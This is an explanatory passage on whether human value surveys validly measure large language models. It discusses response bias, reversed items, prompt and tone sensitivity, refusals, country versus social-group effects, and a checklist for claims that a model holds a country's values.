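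Answering habits matter too. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They scored each person's similarity to a model on a question as

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a model always chooses 3 on a five-point scale, it scores 0.8 in a country where half the people choose 2 and half choose 4, but 0.6 in a country where half choose 1 and half choose 5. Opinion is evenly divided in both countries, yet the model scores as closer to the country where people avoid the extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint, and they had the two highest overall scores (0.745 and 0.708). Wightman and colleagues concluded that extreme answering did not explain their main findings but could account for part of the pattern for these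 two models.

### Whether an item measures the same thing in a model

Similar averages are weak evidence of measurement invariance between people and models. *Position* gives the example of personality questionnaires answered from 1 to 5, on which human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that gives the same answer to every item averages exactly 3, which is within the human range.

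Reversed items can reveal such behaviour if researchers look at them separately. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this for 56 models. In their account, an answer depends on the respondent's trait θ and on a response bias *b*, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a scale from 1 to 5,

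average on ordinary items = θ + b

average on reversed items = 6 − θ + b

Respondents' average scores on the ordinary and reversed items correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait (θ), and positively if they differ mainly in bias (*b*). On a 300-item personality inventory, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variation in θ and *b*, which is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

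An invented pair of models shows why this undermines a scale score.

| Invented model | Loyalty items | Reversed items | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Both models favour loyalty to the same slight degree, and the gap between their scores is entirely due to bias. A developer who used only the loyalty items would still find that the first model matches Country A exactly and the second matches Country B.

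The usual check on a scale is whether its items correlate with one another. It would not catch this bias, which pushes all the ordinary items in the same direction and so makes them correlate. Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments, 24 of them on attitudes to risk, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of consistency) of 0.85 to 0.96, normally a sign of a good scale. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero. Across the instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people.

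None of the 29 instruments was a value survey, so the size of the bias in value surveys is unknown. The ten proprietary models had about half the bias of the open-weight ones, but they included GPT-5.4 and are no longer current. The correlations also reflect differences between models, so a view that all the models expressed consistently would add nothing to the correlations. The result therefore casts more doubt on a ranking of models than on a finding that applies to all of them.

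A model's answers to a value questionnaire can also be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary requests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten of Schwartz's values for each of eight open-weight models, first by the model's questionnaire answers and then by the probability it gave to prewritten replies to real requests for advice or opinions. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.3 on average, while rankings from two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74. People's questionnaire answers, however, helped predict which of the replies they identified with. The probability of a prewritten reply is closer to ordinary use than a rating scale is, though it doesn't show exactly what the model would write.

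Libovický tested whether models' answers to different questions correlate in the same way as people's answers do. For example, people who want religion to have a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across respondents in each country, and did the same across repeated runs of each model. He then measured how much these sets of correlations differed.

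A model can match a country's average answers without reproducing how its people combine their opinions. A small Mistral model that reasoned before answering had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from the American averages, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. But the correlations between its answers were 1.62 units from the American ones, whereas those of any two countries in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's. This may be partly because the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier answers.

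### How far the prompt moves a model

The same Mistral model's results also depended heavily on how the software picked each word. With some randomness, as in normal use, the model's mean squared difference from the United States was 0.022. When the software always picked the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188. The largest difference between any two countries in the study, Germany and Iran, was 0.069.

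Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models, mostly small open-weight ones. They put the ten questions in English with 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

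The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that they could score. Adding the two spreads is a strict way to combine them. If each is 0.6 and the models' spread is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, but treating them as independent gives √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. The ratio also describes a single prompt, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged over ten prompts for most of their models. It compares the noise with differences between models, not between countries, so if nearly all the models give answers that fully accept homosexuality, a little noise can raise the ratio above 1 even though every model's answers are clearly far from Jordan's.

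The effect of tone is harder to dismiss, because averaging over prompts in one tone doesn't remove it. Changing the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study. Another model moved by at most 0.11, so the margin of error has to be measured for each model. Changing the language of the prompt can also move a model.

Two models had no position on the map because they refused some questions under every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, would not answer the one about national pride. Countries differ sharply on these subjects, so substituting a midpoint answer would have given the models misleading positions.

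The broad result of the earlier study held. All ten models with a position on the map, including those developed in China, were in the self-expression half. The evidence that these models answer more like Western publics than like Jordanians is much stronger than the evidence that a particular model answers like Finns.

### Country or social group

A model's answers might resemble those of Swedes only because Sweden has many educated, secular people. Wightman and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by comparing the effect of a respondent's country with that of 15 social traits, such as education, income and religion. The models' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09 on the similarity score. The widest gap for any single trait was 0.05, between Protestants on one side and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other. The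 models' answers were also closer to those of better-educated and financially secure people. Reweighting the samples so that all countries had a similar social make-up hardly changed the differences between countries.

Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as all 15 traits together. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%. But on the 21 items of the old Human Values Scale, country explained much less for most models, and less than the social traits did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions, which cover opinions as well as values, may partly capture a country's political climate and media. The language of the questionnaire and local answering habits also vary by country, so some of the country effect may come from measurement.

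Whether a model's answers resemble those of a particular country depends on the questions asked. Country and social traits together explained less than half of the variation between individuals, so a model whose answers are close to the Swedish average will still be a poor match for many Swedes.

### Tests built for AI, and what surveys are still good for

*Position* compares giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers chose and scored the items according to how people's answers varied, and nothing guarantees that a model's answers vary for the same reasons. The paper recommends that researchers start from how models behave, define traits that describe this behaviour, and then write and validate new items.

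*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 scenarios written for models, each with two defensible courses of action that represent opposite values. The models ranked in broadly the same order across subjects, roles, sampling settings and two languages (English and Russian), even though their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. This stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but the test has a design flaw. An automatic check could tell which answer raised the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of those it was the second answer. The order of the answers never changed, so a model that prefers the second option would appear more secular and emancipative.

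Even when questionnaire items are written specifically for models, the answers may not predict behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire about tendencies such as flattery and excessive refusal, and reports a gap between self-reports and behaviour across 25 models.

A more basic problem is that no people have taken the GYROval test, so it cannot show which country a model resembles. If people did take it, researchers would again have to establish invariance, this time between people and models. Instead of comparing averages, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has people and models sort the same statements by priority and compares how each group organises the trade-offs. Its human results are specific to one language and a small group of participants.

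Survey items are still useful. Users ask models about abortion or immigration, and the answers matter to them whether or not they reflect a stable value. A developer can also give a model the same items before and after training, with identical prompts, to see whether its answers have changed. Broad patterns that recur across surveys, prompts and measures, such as models' tendency to give Western answers, are unlikely to come from one badly worded question.

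Using models in place of respondents is much riskier. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered a questionnaire about their work. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships between attitudes, which might be enough for a pilot study. But their answers covered a narrower range than the employees' and produced four statistically significant indirect effects absent from the human data. Overall, the best model's answers were no more realistic than those generated by a simple statistical method fitted to other respondents' answers.

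### A checklist for "this model has the values of Country B"

1. Which questions did the model answer? Ten questions about religion, sexuality and trust can't support a claim about values in general.
2. Is there evidence that these questions are comparable across the countries in the study? Without it, the order of countries with similar distances means little.
3. Did the researchers use reversed items and vary the order of the options? If not, a preference for one end of the scale, or for the second option, could explain the match.
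4. How far did the model move when the wording, tone, language or sampling changed? If rewording moves it by 0.6 units, a study cannot distinguish a country 0.3 units away from one 0.5 units away.
5. How did the researchers treat refusals? They should report them for each question and should not replace them with midpoint answers.
6. How does the distance compare with the distances between real countries, and does a second measure give the same nearest countries?
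7. Do the model's answers go together as they do among people in Country B? Matching averages don't show this.
8. Would another group fit better, such as graduates or non-religious people in several countries?
9. Does the model favour the same values when it gives advice or completes a task? Without such evidence, the claim should be that it answers these questions like the average person in Country B.
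10. Which version of the model did the researchers test, and could it have memorised the published survey results?
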